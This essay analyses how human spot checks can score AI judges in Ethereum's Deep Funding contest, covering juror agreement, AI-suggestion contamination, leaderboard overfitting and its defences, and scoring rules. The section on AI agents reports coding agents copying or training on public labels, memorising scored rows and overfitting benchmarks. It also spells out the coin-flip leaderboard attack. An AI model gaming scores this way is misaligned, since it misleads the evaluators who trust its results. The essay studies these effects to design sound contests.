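
Three people have analysed the answers from the trial. In August 2025, kronosapiens, a volunteer who helped design the voting process, published an analysis of 611 votes that 51 jurors cast between December 2024 and March 2025. Gasquez's *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* covers 407 comparisons by 37 jurors. Niemerg counts about 650 comparisons by 45 jurors over roughly nine months. The numbers differ because each analyst used a different subset of the data. Gasquez's, for instance, left out the comparisons that the organisers held back for the final ranking.

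| Analysis | What jurors compared | Answers | How often they agreed on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| kronosapiens | Ethereum's core software | 402 | 63%, on 60 pairs with exactly two votes |
| kronosapiens | general libraries that the core software uses | 209 | 89%, on 28 pairs with exactly two votes |
| Gasquez | Ethereum's core software | 407 | unanimous on 58% of 69 pairs with several votes |
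| Niemerg | all trial comparisons | about 650 | 60% |

The core projects are all important, so choosing between them is hard. The libraries range from critical components to shell scripting utilities, so most choices between them are easy. Both of kronosapiens's figures are rough because there are so few pairs. The 95% interval is about 51% to 75% for the core projects, where coin flips would give 50%, and about 73% to 96% for the libraries.

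kronosapiens took the 89% as a sign that the method was ready for wider use. Niemerg's verdict on the same part of the trial is that it largely failed, because the lists were full of irrelevant dependencies and jurors had to compare critical libraries with formatting packages. Both can be right. Jurors agree on such questions because the answer is obvious, but any competent judge will get them right too, so they do little to show which judge is best. The labels that separate good judges come from close calls, where jurors agree least.

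The people designing the trial couldn't agree on whether a juror should take five seconds or ten minutes to judge a pair. The median was 2.8 minutes for core projects and 1.3 minutes for libraries. kronosapiens found no relationship between time and the stated ratio for core projects. When two jurors judged the same pair of libraries, the one who took longer usually gave a smaller ratio but seldom picked a different winner. kronosapiens concluded that organisers should ask for more and faster decisions, but the data are too weak to support this. They don't measure whether the jurors' answers were right. Jurors may also have taken longer over harder pairs, and the time between votes includes the time they spent typing their reasons.

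### How much one juror can matter

Gasquez removed each juror in turn and recalculated every project's weight. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons, 4% of the data, changed the weights by an average of 33.5%. Removing the next most influential juror's 23 comparisons changed them by 5.5%. The first juror's influence came from extreme multipliers.

A single juror had answered 252 of the 321 different pairs, so other jurors had little chance to correct that juror. When only one juror links a project to the other projects, that juror's multiplier largely sets the project's share.

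Jurors were better at ordering projects than at judging how far apart the projects were. Gasquez found no juror who preferred A to B and B to C but C to A. Some gave ratios that couldn't all be true, such as rating A 3 times B and B 2 times C, but A only 2 times C. The absence of circular preferences is limited evidence of consistent ordering, because the median juror made 12 comparisons among 47 projects and so rarely had the chance to contradict an earlier choice.

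The ratios also fitted the data poorly. Another entry in the same thread fitted shares to the jurors' comparisons and still had a mean squared error of 4.2. If the entry used natural logarithms, the typical answer differed from the fitted ratio by a factor of nearly eight.

### What disagreement costs

Suppose first that every pair has one right answer and that jurors make independent mistakes. If each juror is right with probability *q*, two jurors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

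*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.63

This gives *q* = (1 + √(2 × 0.63 − 1))/2, or about 75.5%. For the libraries, where jurors agreed 89% of the time, *q* is about 94%.

A perfect judge would therefore match a single juror on only 75.5% of the core pairs. Organisers who required the winner to match the jurors on 85% of the checks would reject it. In general, a judge with true accuracy *a* gets an expected score of

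(1 − *q*) + *a*(2*q* − 1) = 0.245 + 0.51*a*

Each point of real accuracy now adds only half a point to the score. The judges from the earlier example, which were right on 82% and 80% of items, would score 66.3% and 65.3%.

With perfect labels, the better judge matches the label on 60% of the items where the two judges disagree. With one fallible juror per item, it matches on only 55%, and this smaller margin over chance raises the number of checks needed from about 1,950 to about 7,500, roughly four times as many. The factor is 1/(2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the probability that a juror's label is correct. Because the 63% agreement rate between jurors is uncertain, the true factor could be as low as two or higher than fifty. At Niemerg's 60% agreement, it would be five.

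Having three jurors vote on each item would raise the accuracy of the labels to about 85%. The organisers would then need about 4,000 items, but that means 12,000 answers instead of 7,500, so jurors' time is again better spent on new items than on second opinions. Some items still need a second answer because otherwise nobody can estimate *q*.

Disagreement may also explain a result that Niemerg attributes to exaggeration. The median juror said the better project was 5 times as valuable, but in the weights that best fit all the comparisons, the median ratio was 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors overstated differences by a factor of about three. But opposite answers cancel out in the fit. If jurors disagree 40% of the time, then by the same formula each of them picks the generally preferred project about 72% of the time. If they all give a multiplier of 5, the average of their logarithms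 is (0.72 − 0.28) × ln 5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2. Most of the gap between 5 and 1.8 could therefore appear without any general tendency to exaggerate. The effect would be smaller if jurors gave lower multipliers when they went against the majority.

### When there is no single right answer

Jurors may also disagree because they want different things. One may value the software that keeps the network running, and another the tools that bring in new developers. They can disagree even if both know all the facts and apply their own standards without error. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, similarly concluded that the variation between people who score funding proposals reflected disagreement that could not be eliminated, probably because they were doing different things.

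The agreement rate isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. If 75.5% of jurors sincerely prefer one project and 24.5% sincerely prefer the other, two random jurors will agree 63% of the time, the same rate as if they all preferred the same project but each had a 24.5% chance of answering by mistake. Asking the same jurors the same questions a few months later would help, because people who make random mistakes will often change their answers, while people with different values will mostly repeat them. None of the three analyses reports such a test.

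If the difference is one of values, "the best judge" means the one that best predicts this particular jury, and how the jury's disagreements are settled depends on the form of the question. Suppose 60% of jurors think A is 5 times as valuable as B, and 40% think B is 5 times as valuable as A. If jurors only pick a winner, the judge that always sides with the majority scores best, and the minority loses every such decision. If they give ratios and the organisers average the logarithms, the best answer is that A is 1.4 times as valuable as B, which no juror believes.

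Organisers could instead ask the judges for probabilities. If 60% of jurors pick A, the best answer would then be a 60% chance that a juror picks A. Gasquez's essay on weight allocation recommends something close to this, with a penalty for a judge that gives a 99-to-1 split when the jury is divided. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that a majority label looks the same whether people were nearly unanimous or nearly evenly split.

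Choosing jurors also means making a choice about values, because a different mix of client developers and tool builders could change which judge wins even if every juror answers perfectly. In the round after the trial, anyone with a registered Ethereum Name Service name could submit answers, but a three-person committee that included Mehta decided which ones counted. The committee was supposed to choose answers with strong written reasons. People tend to find reasons stronger when they share the values behind them, so the committee could easily narrow the range of views without meaning to.

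### How Verdict collected the next set of labels

Niemerg built a new voting app, Verdict, between October and December 2025 to fix the trial's problems. Jurors start by naming the three projects they consider most valuable, and the app adds seven random ones, which they can swap for others. They then compare pairs, skipping any they don't feel qualified to judge. On a separate screen, they say how much of a project's value comes from its own work and how much from the software it depends on.

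The public launch, which Buterin reposted, brought in about 50 logins over roughly three months, and only about 20 jurors completed the whole process. Most of the data came from people the organisers already knew and had messaged personally. Almost all the answers about dependencies came from sessions Mehta held with a project's maintainers, in person or on a call. Niemerg concludes that motivation is a bigger obstacle than the interface, and recommends requiring each project to supply a juror before it can receive money. That would bring in people who know the software well, but each would have a financial interest in the result.

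The app also uses AI to give jurors a summary of each project, a suggested winner with a multiplier and an explanation, and, for dependencies, a table with the weights already filled in. Jurors praised the summaries most. People who might have skipped an unfamiliar pair read the summaries and answered it. Maintainers with lists of up to 70 dependencies typically corrected four to seven entries in the table, and several said the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important dependencies.

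### When the answer key comes from a competitor

The suggested winners come from Nalla-1, a model that Niemerg built on project weights published by Gasquez. For each pair, Niemerg used those weights to work out a winner and a ratio, and told a language model to disagree with those results less than 10% of the time. Gasquez's weights also influenced the summaries, though less visibly, because the prompt that produced them included each project's rank in those weights and examples of how to describe projects of different importance.

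Gasquez had led the public leaderboard for most of the 2025 contest, and he entered the next one too. His published weights appear to come from Arbitron, his tool in which several language models compare projects in pairs. One competitor's AI-generated opinions therefore shaped the suggestions that jurors saw while making the labels used to choose among competitors. The arrangement was not secret, and Niemerg asked other model builders to contribute suggestions too, but none had by the time he wrote.

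Even a small amount of copying can change the winner. Take two judges who make independent errors on yes-or-no questions. Judge X supplies the suggestions and would match the jurors' own opinions on 70% of pairs. Judge Y would match them on 75%, and agrees with X on 60%. Now suppose that jurors copy the suggestion on a fifth of the pairs and give their own opinion on the rest:

- X's score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.
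- Y's score is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 75% = 72%.

The worse judge wins whenever jurors copy more than one answer in nine, and collecting more labels makes this wrong result more certain.

Competitors noticed the same problem with the pre-filled dependency weights. Anas, an entrant in the 2026 contest, guessed that most jurors would edit only a few values, so he based his model mainly on the app's starting weights. Another entrant trained a model to predict how jurors would change those weights. A dependency's rank in the starting weights accounted for 60% of the model's feature importance, a measure of how much each input contributes to the predictions.

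Maintainers did change the starting weights. For the three projects whose final weights were public, Anas found that the starting weights differed from the final weights by a total of 1.037, so the maintainers had moved about a sixth of the credit on average. In one of those projects, three dependencies ended up with exactly 20% each, which looks more like a person's decision than a model's output. Nobody knows whether the maintainers left the other five-sixths alone because the AI was right or because changing a number takes more effort than leaving it.

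### Experiments on AI suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. Participants who had to do the extra work of supplying a correction for each error they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so paying Verdict's jurors might attract more of them without making them check the AI's numbers more carefully.

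These questions had correct answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied a task closer to Deep Funding's, in which 410 people decided which themes applied to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. The suggestions didn't save time, although an extra question about their quality may have slowed people down. Participants who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Language models scored significantly higher when the researchers evaluated them against these participants' labels.

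That experiment shows the circularity in Verdict and also casts doubt on one of the reported benefits. Niemerg's jurors said that the summaries made them more confident, but Schroeder and colleagues' participants also became more confident, without a significant change in their scores on questions that tested basic understanding. The participants in both experiments were online workers. Maintainers of Ethereum software should be harder to sway on projects they know, but a juror who needs a summary to compare two projects doesn't know them well.

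Most of the benefits don't require showing jurors an answer. Niemerg's system also cut a list of 13,099 dependencies to 5,314 by removing those a project doesn't use directly. Organisers could show maintainers the shorter list without any weights. A human or AI could also write summaries of what each project does without knowing its rank.

An organiser could measure the effect of the suggestions by hiding them on a random half of the comparisons. But with 20 jurors answering ten comparisons each, this test could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 percentage points or more in how often jurors agree with the suggestion. In the example above, copying one answer in nine raises that agreement by about three points, which is enough to make the worse judge score as well as the better one. It would be safer to record each juror's answer before showing the suggestion, let the juror revise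 it afterwards if that helps with the funding decision, and score the judges only on the first answer.

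## How competitors come to fit the checked sample

A competitor who submits once can fit the checked sample only by luck, but one who sees a score, changes something and submits again can use the feedback to fit it. Most contests allow this by showing a leaderboard, which ranks judges by their score on some of the checked items, and accepting new entries until a deadline. One Deep Funding entrant, for instance, kept making the shares more unequal because the score rose each time. A rising score may mean that a judge has improved on every kind of item, or it may reflect *adaptive overfitting*, in which repeated feedback raises the score on the checked items without improving the judge's performance on the unchecked ones.

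A competitor can come to fit the checked sample without cheating. Suppose it rewords a prompt, and the new wording changes 10% of the judge's yes-or-no answers without making them better or worse overall. With 100 checks, the score will typically move about 3 points up or down by chance. If the competitor keeps only the changes that raise the score, each one adds about 2.5 points by chance. With 10,000 checks, each adds about a quarter of a point.

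### Why the guarantee for fixed judges fails

The earlier margin of error covered all twenty judges at once by adding up twenty small risks. That works only if the judges don't depend on the sample. Once competitors respond to scores, the calculation has to cover every list of answers they might have submitted, including those they would have submitted if earlier scores had been different.

Mania, Miller and colleagues count those lists in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). A score on *n* checks can take *n* + 1 values, so a competitor who follows a fixed method could arrive at any of (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) lists by the *k*th submission. With 100 checks and 20 submissions, that is about 10³⁸ lists. Using this number in the same formula widens the margin from 18 points to 68, too wide to guarantee anything useful. With 10,000 checks, the margin widens from under 2 points to about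 9.

Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that a competitor can exploit a wide margin without knowing anything about the task.

### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

Their method works on yes-or-no questions and has four steps:

1. Fill in *k* complete lists of answers by tossing coins.
2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Throw away every list that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, submit the majority answer of the remaining lists.

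A list that survives step 3 has, by luck, done slightly better than chance. It is right on average on about 1/2 + 0.4/√*n* of the checked items, or roughly 54% when there are 100. Each surviving list therefore gives a little information about the hidden labels, and a vote combines this information because random errors partly cancel and the small advantage remains. The final score exceeds 50% by about 0.225 × √(*k*/*n*) when *k* is much smaller than *n*. The table gives approximate expected scores.

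| Coin-flip lists submitted | Final score, 100 labels | Final score, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 51% |
| 100 | 71% | 52% |
| 500 | 89% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 57% |

The final list is still right about half the time on the unchecked items. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to compute the leaderboard score. That score improved rapidly with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

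The competitor can use the majority vote without knowing which items the jurors checked, which makes it much more dangerous to sparse checking than the trial-and-error method described earlier. That method changes one answer at a time, so it needs about as many submissions as there are items. The number of submissions the majority vote needs depends only on how many items the jurors checked. A hundred coin-flip lists bring the score on 100 checks to 71% whether the full list has a thousand items or a million. Checking a small share of the items reduces precision very little when judges are fixed, but it gives no protection against this attack.

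Few competitors would submit coin flips, but many do something similar with real models. Mania and colleagues point out that the coin-flip attack resembles selective ensembling, in which a competitor combines their own best-scoring models.

### What the defences guarantee and what they cost

The standard defence is to divide the checked items at random into a public set, whose scores competitors see during the contest, and a private set, which the organisers score at the end. Competitors answer every item without knowing which set it is in. They see no private scores before the deadline, so their final entries cannot depend on the private labels, and the ordinary margin of error applies again. The drawback is that the organisers can no longer use the public labels to help choose the winner.

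A public set can still mislead competitors when there is also a private one. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one entrant's record in a Kaggle contest. The entry with the best private score, 0.860, scored only 0.844 on the public set, below several entries with lower private scores, so anyone choosing by the public leaderboard would have dropped it.

The private set also has to stay private between contests. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. For a newer version of the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bars public-set scores from the official leaderboard, and the test's makers released a program that gets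 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions.

**Limits on submissions** reduce *k*. To keep the coin-flip gain below 5 points, organisers could allow about 500 submissions with 10,000 labels, but only about five with 100. Honest competitors limited to five submissions would learn very little from the leaderboard. A limit per account also fails if one person opens several accounts, because the coin-flip lists are independent and can come from different accounts. Rounding the scores helps less than it seems to, because Blum and Hardt's proof still applies if organisers round to steps of 1/√*n*, or 10 points with 100 labels.

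The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, is a leaderboard that shows a competitor's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 3 points, a competitor who scores 72% after a previous best of 70% still sees 70%.

This works because most submissions now reveal almost nothing. A score can rise by 3 points or more at most about 33 times between 0% and 100%, so there are far fewer possible histories than before. The bound on the error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With 10,000 labels and the best choice of margin, the theorem implies with 95% probability that the leaderboard's error is below about 15 points after 100 submissions and about 17 after 10,000. With 100 labels, the bound is more than 70 points.

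The Ladder does much better in practice than this worst case. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, it held the coin-flip attack's gain to about what the best of *k* random lists would be expected to gain by luck. They also reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 public labels, and the rankings barely changed. For that test they set the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best.

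The drawback is again greater when labels are few. Suppose a competitor's new version is 2 points better and changes 10% of the answers. With 100 checks, it would pass the automatic test about a third of the time, while a version that changes as many answers without being any better would pass about a seventh of the time. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also found a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

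The Ladder's protection weakens further when organisers report several scores, such as one for each type of question. An entry that doesn't set an overall record may still be the best on some combination of types, so entrants learn from more of their submissions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that in the worst case the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the number of separate scores. They also attacked four real benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions that randomly chose which of two language models would answer each question. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the attacker finished first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials on average. When it revealed all the scores of each entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every score, the figure was 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave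 open how often this problem arises in ordinary development, but organisers with few labels have a good reason to publish a single score.

**The reusable holdout**, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, compares a judge's score on the competitor's own labelled training items with its score on the hidden set. If the scores are about the same, the system returns only the training score, which the competitor already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the organisers need a new hidden set. According to Mania and colleagues, the method supports quadratically more queries in the worst case than a plain hidden set.

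With few labels, the added noise has to be very large to slow an attacker much. The score of a coin-flip list on 100 labels already varies by about 5 points by chance. Adding 5 points of noise only doubles the number of submissions the attacker needs. Adding 20 points multiplies that number by seventeen, but makes the score almost useless to honest competitors.

**Fresh checks** are the cleanest defence. If jurors label a new random sample before each round of scoring, no entry can depend on the labels used to score it. Organisers can then publish the old labels after each round, which gives competitors more to learn from than a leaderboard does. However, fresh checks take more juror time. Spreading 300 labels over ten rounds leaves 30 per round, which gives each score a standard error of about 7 points. Each round is also still subject to the winner's curse.

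### What happened on Kaggle

The theory suggests that leaderboards with many submissions soon become meaningless. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), using 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle keeps a public and a private score for each submission. If competitors had fitted the public set, their public scores should have risen above their private ones.

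The researchers looked most closely at 34 contests scored by simple accuracy. They first compared the two scores for all submissions, then for the top 10%, where fitting should be worst. Finally, they calculated how large a gap random splitting alone would produce.

The contests showed little serious overfitting. The contest with the most entries scored 35,247 submissions on a public set of about 249,000 items, and public and private accuracy stayed almost identical. In another large contest, the top entries' public accuracy was about 1 point higher than their private accuracy. Gaps were often larger than chance predicts, especially near the top, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to change which entries were good.

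Five of the 34 contests had clearly inflated public scores. In one, the organisers hadn't split the items at random. Another had about 4,000 items, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 items, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues set all five aside as special cases, partly because small sets produce large gaps by chance. They suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

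### Why the scores held up

One explanation is that competitors act as if a Ladder were in place. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements ignore most of the small fluctuations that cause overfitting.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and recorded which photographs each model got right. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs. If they had made mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on 28% of the photographs.

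This similarity limits overfitting because a sample that happens to overstate one model's accuracy will overstate that of its near-copies by about the same amount. Trying another similar model therefore adds less chance of a misleadingly high score than trying an unrelated one. By a standard calculation, 50,000 photographs are enough to measure about 257,000 fixed models to within 1 point, and accounting for the measured similarity raises that number about fourfold. Models that an automatic search developed one after another, using earlier results, were even more alike.

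Judges built on the same few commercial language models would probably be similar too. This similarity slows overfitting, but it also means the judges share errors, which makes combining them less useful. Ordinary competitors tend to submit similar judges, but someone who submits coin flips makes their entries as different from each other as possible, so similarity doesn't slow overfitting in that case.

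Mania and colleagues cite work by Feldman and colleagues suggesting that tasks with many categories are harder to overfit, because a random guess is less likely to match the hidden label. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while a juror choosing between two projects has two possible answers.

### A few hundred noisy labels

Kaggle's good record on overfitting doesn't carry over to a typical set of spot checks. Most of the contests that support it had thousands or hundreds of thousands of labels, and the effect of luck on a score shrinks with the square root of that number. A habit that inflates scores by only 0.2 points on 250,000 labels could inflate them by 10 points on 100. The small contests that Roelofs and colleagues set aside most resemble human spot checks.

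Jurors' mistakes make the problem worse. An honest judge can't predict a random mistake, but a competitor who fits the sample fits the mistakes as well. If the jurors' labels are all correct, a judge that is right on 82% of items scores 82% on average, and a coin-flipper needs about 280 submissions to match that score on 100 checks. If jurors are right only 75.5% of the time, as the agreement rate on Deep Funding's core projects suggested, the honest judge scores about 66% on average. The coin-flipper then needs only about 60 submissions to match the honest judge, and about 160 to match the expected score of a judge that is always right.

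A private set would expose the coin-flipper but may not expose a competitor who has learned one juror's tastes. In Deep Funding's trial, one juror judged most of the pairs. If organisers split answers like these at random, the same juror will dominate both sets, and a judge that copies that juror's quirks will do well on both. The Kaggle contest had a similar weakness because its thousands of items came from the brain recordings of only seven people, so they held much less independent information than their number suggests. Organisers could put each juror's answers entirely in one set, so that the jurors who decide the winner have no influence on the leaderboard. They would need enough jurors for both groups to be representative.

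### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Even a leaderboard that constantly collects new human judgements can favour competitors who get extra attempts. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

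A company that publishes the highest of several noisy ratings gains from the winner's curse even if all its versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits such noise when it picks the best of many ratings. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models measured with the same precision would score about 20 points too high on average.

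The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation can't settle this, because their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena says Singh and colleagues chose the spread of ratings in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive after release. That estimate is consistent with the size of the noise at 3,000 votes. LMArena also says any company may test multiple versions, under a policy it has published since March 2024.

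New votes remove the luck from a rating. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, the score would be provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. But companies also learn what voters like from private tests, and new votes from the same kind of voter won't correct for that. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI grader, so the result doesn't show an equal gain with human voters.

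The software developer Simon Willison further objected that unpublished scores hide useful information about how well a company is doing overall. A company that tested 27 versions with widely varying scores is in a different position from one that got the same published rating with its only version. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to a few private versions, perhaps three at a time. An organiser of spot checks could easily do both, since each entry is only a list of answers.

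### When AI agents do the competing

The evidence from Kaggle comes from people, who have limited time and energy, but AI agents can now write, test and submit entries continuously. OpenAI saw the effect in 2026 when it ran Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. The vast majority of entrants said they had used coding agents.

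Many entries in OpenAI's contest made small changes to the current leaders. Good ideas spread quickly this way, but so did bad ones. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and took it further. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many for its staff to inspect, so it built an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review. OpenAI doesn't report how the winning entries scored on fresh data, so we can't tell whether they had overfitted the test set.

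Per-person submission limits can fail to prevent overfitting to the checked sample when entries and scores are public. The average entrant submitted only about twice, but entrants can build on each other's work, so the whole field can fit the sample like one competitor with 2,000 submissions.

Agents that can see the answers often use them. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave 13 coding agents 34 tasks based on Kaggle contests and repeatedly asked them to raise a public score. The public labels were in the agents' working folder. In 403 of 1,326 runs, an agent took a shortcut such as copying those labels or training on them. More capable agents took shortcuts more often. In a separate test, explicitly telling agents not to take such shortcuts cut the share of runs in which they did so from 100% to 8%.

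Agents can't directly copy labels from hidden spot checks, so these rates don't apply to them. An agent with many submissions could still recover the labels through its scores, and might do so without being prompted. Telling agents that there is a held-out set may help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents memorised the rows that determined its score, and stopped when a paragraph in its instructions disclosed that there was a held-out set.

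Agents also overfit without copying anything. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had language models speed up programs for graphics chips and found that 16 of 53 improvements disappeared in settings the models hadn't been scored on. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), two of four systems that improve code by repeated trial raised their public score while lowering their private one on at least 30% of the problems scored. Small test sets can exaggerate such reversals. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes an entry with a public score of 45.45 and a private score of 63.64. These scores match 5/11 and 7/11, so the 18-point jump may be a difference of two tasks out of eleven.

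In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model improve a program that predicts types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes. The system kept the change that scored best on a fixed set of 2,000 labelled examples if it beat the current version. The researchers then measured every accepted change on 50,000 other examples.

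Nearly a fifth of the accepted changes turned out to be useless or harmful, but the harmful ones were mostly small and the good ones outweighed them. The final program improved by 7.0 points, and the gain measured on the reused labels was only 0.4 points too high. With 10,000 labels, it was about 0.15 points too high. If the error due to chance shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the same process would overstate the gain by about 2 points with 100 labels, which is as large as the difference between the 82% and 80% judges. This extrapolation is rough, and the model also had feedback from 20,000 separate examples, which probably kept it from relying too much on the reused set.

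Sun and colleagues' defence goes further than the Ladder by telling the AI only whether the system accepted a change, never the score, and by requiring stronger evidence as the rounds and acceptances add up. It made no false acceptances in 60 runs, and the final programs were as good as those from the simple method. But it needs thousands of labels to detect small improvements, and with 100 it would reject almost every change.

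With only a few hundred labels, organisers may do better without a leaderboard. They could publish 100 labelled items and keep 200 for one final score. Competitors would learn much more from seeing which items they got wrong than from a single percentage, and could test as many versions as they liked on their own computers. They might overfit the published items badly, but those items would not count towards the final score.

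## How scoring rules and prizes change what competitors submit

Competitors who never see a score can't fit their answers to the checked sample, but what the organisers pay for still affects how much work they do and how bold those answers are.

### How large the reward has to be

Suppose the organisers pay a bonus *b* for every checked item that a competitor gets right. Careful work costs *c* per item and raises the chance of a right answer by *g*. Jurors check each item with probability *p*, so care on one item earns *p* × *g* × *b* on average. It pays only if

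*b* ≥ *c* / (*p* × *g*)

At Buterin's rate of a hundred checks per million items, the chance *p* that an item is checked is 0.0001. If judging carefully costs one cent per item and raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the bonus for a correct answer on a checked item must be at least $1,000 to cover that cost.

The competitor then spends $10,000 on the full list and expects ten extra bonuses of $1,000 each, which cover the cost. With 1,000 checks, the bonus could fall to $100, because the competitor would expect 100 extra bonuses. Sparse checking therefore saves the jurors' time but doesn't reduce the total needed to pay for the competitors' effort.

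A careful competitor collects about $90,000 in this example, because it also gets paid for the 80 answers it would have got right without trying. The organisers could pay only for right answers beyond the first 80, which would bring the average payment down to about $10,000. But a careless competitor would still collect about $1,600 on average from lucky scores, so the bonus would have to rise somewhat.

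The condition is much weaker when one fixed model answers everything and the competitor improves the model itself, because developing a better prompt takes the same work whether the list has a thousand items or a million. If that work costs *F* and jurors make *n* checks, it pays when the bonus *b* is at least *F*/(*n* × *g*), where *g* is the gain in accuracy. With 100 checks, a $500 improvement that adds 10 points of accuracy pays if the bonus is at least $50. The cost per item matters only if the better model is more expensive to run, and organisers can take over that cost by collecting the models and running them.

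Improvements that help only on rare items are hard to pay for. A filter against planted text that corrects one answer in a thousand adds an average of 0.1 right answers per hundred checks. With a hundred checks, the bonus would have to be $5,000 per right answer to cover $500 of work on the filter.

If there is a single prize instead of bonuses, effort raises a competitor's chance of winning it. Two equally good judges each win half the time. In the earlier example with 100 checks, two extra points of accuracy raised a judge's chance of winning to 74%, so a competitor for a $10,000 prize can justify spending up to $2,400 to gain those two points.

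### Scoring shares of credit

Competitors also put their effort into whatever improves their score under the scoring rule. Deep Funding's organisers have used two rules to score the shares of credit that judges assign to projects. In 2025, they squared the difference between the logarithm of each ratio a juror gave for two projects and the logarithm of the judge's ratio for the same two. In 2026, they worked out shares from the jurors' comparisons and added up the absolute differences from the judge's shares.

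An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the jurors' comparisons of three projects fit shares of 70%, 28% and 2% exactly.

| | Jurors | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 70% | 70.99% | 60% |
| Project B | 28% | 29% | 37% |
| Project C | 2% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Mean squared error in log ratios (2025) | | 18.9 | 0.17 |
| Sum of absolute errors (2026) | | 4 points | 20 points |

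Entry 2 wins easily under the 2025 rule, and Entry 1 wins easily under the 2026 rule. The 2025 rule uses log ratios, so the error depends on how many times too large or too small a share is. Entry 1 gives project C a two-hundredth of what the jurors would, and a share of exactly zero would make the error infinite. The 2026 rule uses absolute errors, so giving project C almost nothing directly adds only about 2 percentage points to Entry 1's error. In a $350,000 round like the one that followed the trial, Entry 1's shares would give project C $35 instead of $7,000.

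Competitors tailor their submissions to the scoring rule. An entrant in the 2025 thread *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* dropped outside data such as GitHub stars and optimised for "the one thing that matters: the leaderboard score". In 2026, Farooq accepted imprecise shares for small projects to gain accuracy on large ones, because large projects dominate the sum of absolute errors. Ash, another 2026 entrant, found that a model could rank projects well and still score badly because its shares were the wrong size. The jurors were better at ordering projects than at judging how far apart they were, so the rule relies heavily on their weaker skill.

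Absolute error can even make zero the best answer. Suppose that two projects share all the credit, and a competitor thinks there is a 60% chance that the jurors will give the smaller one nothing and a 40% chance that they will give it 5%. Submitting the average, 2%, gives an expected total error of 4.8 points across the two projects, while submitting zero gives 4. Zero does better because it is the median, and *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the median is the best report under absolute error, whereas the mean is best under squared error.

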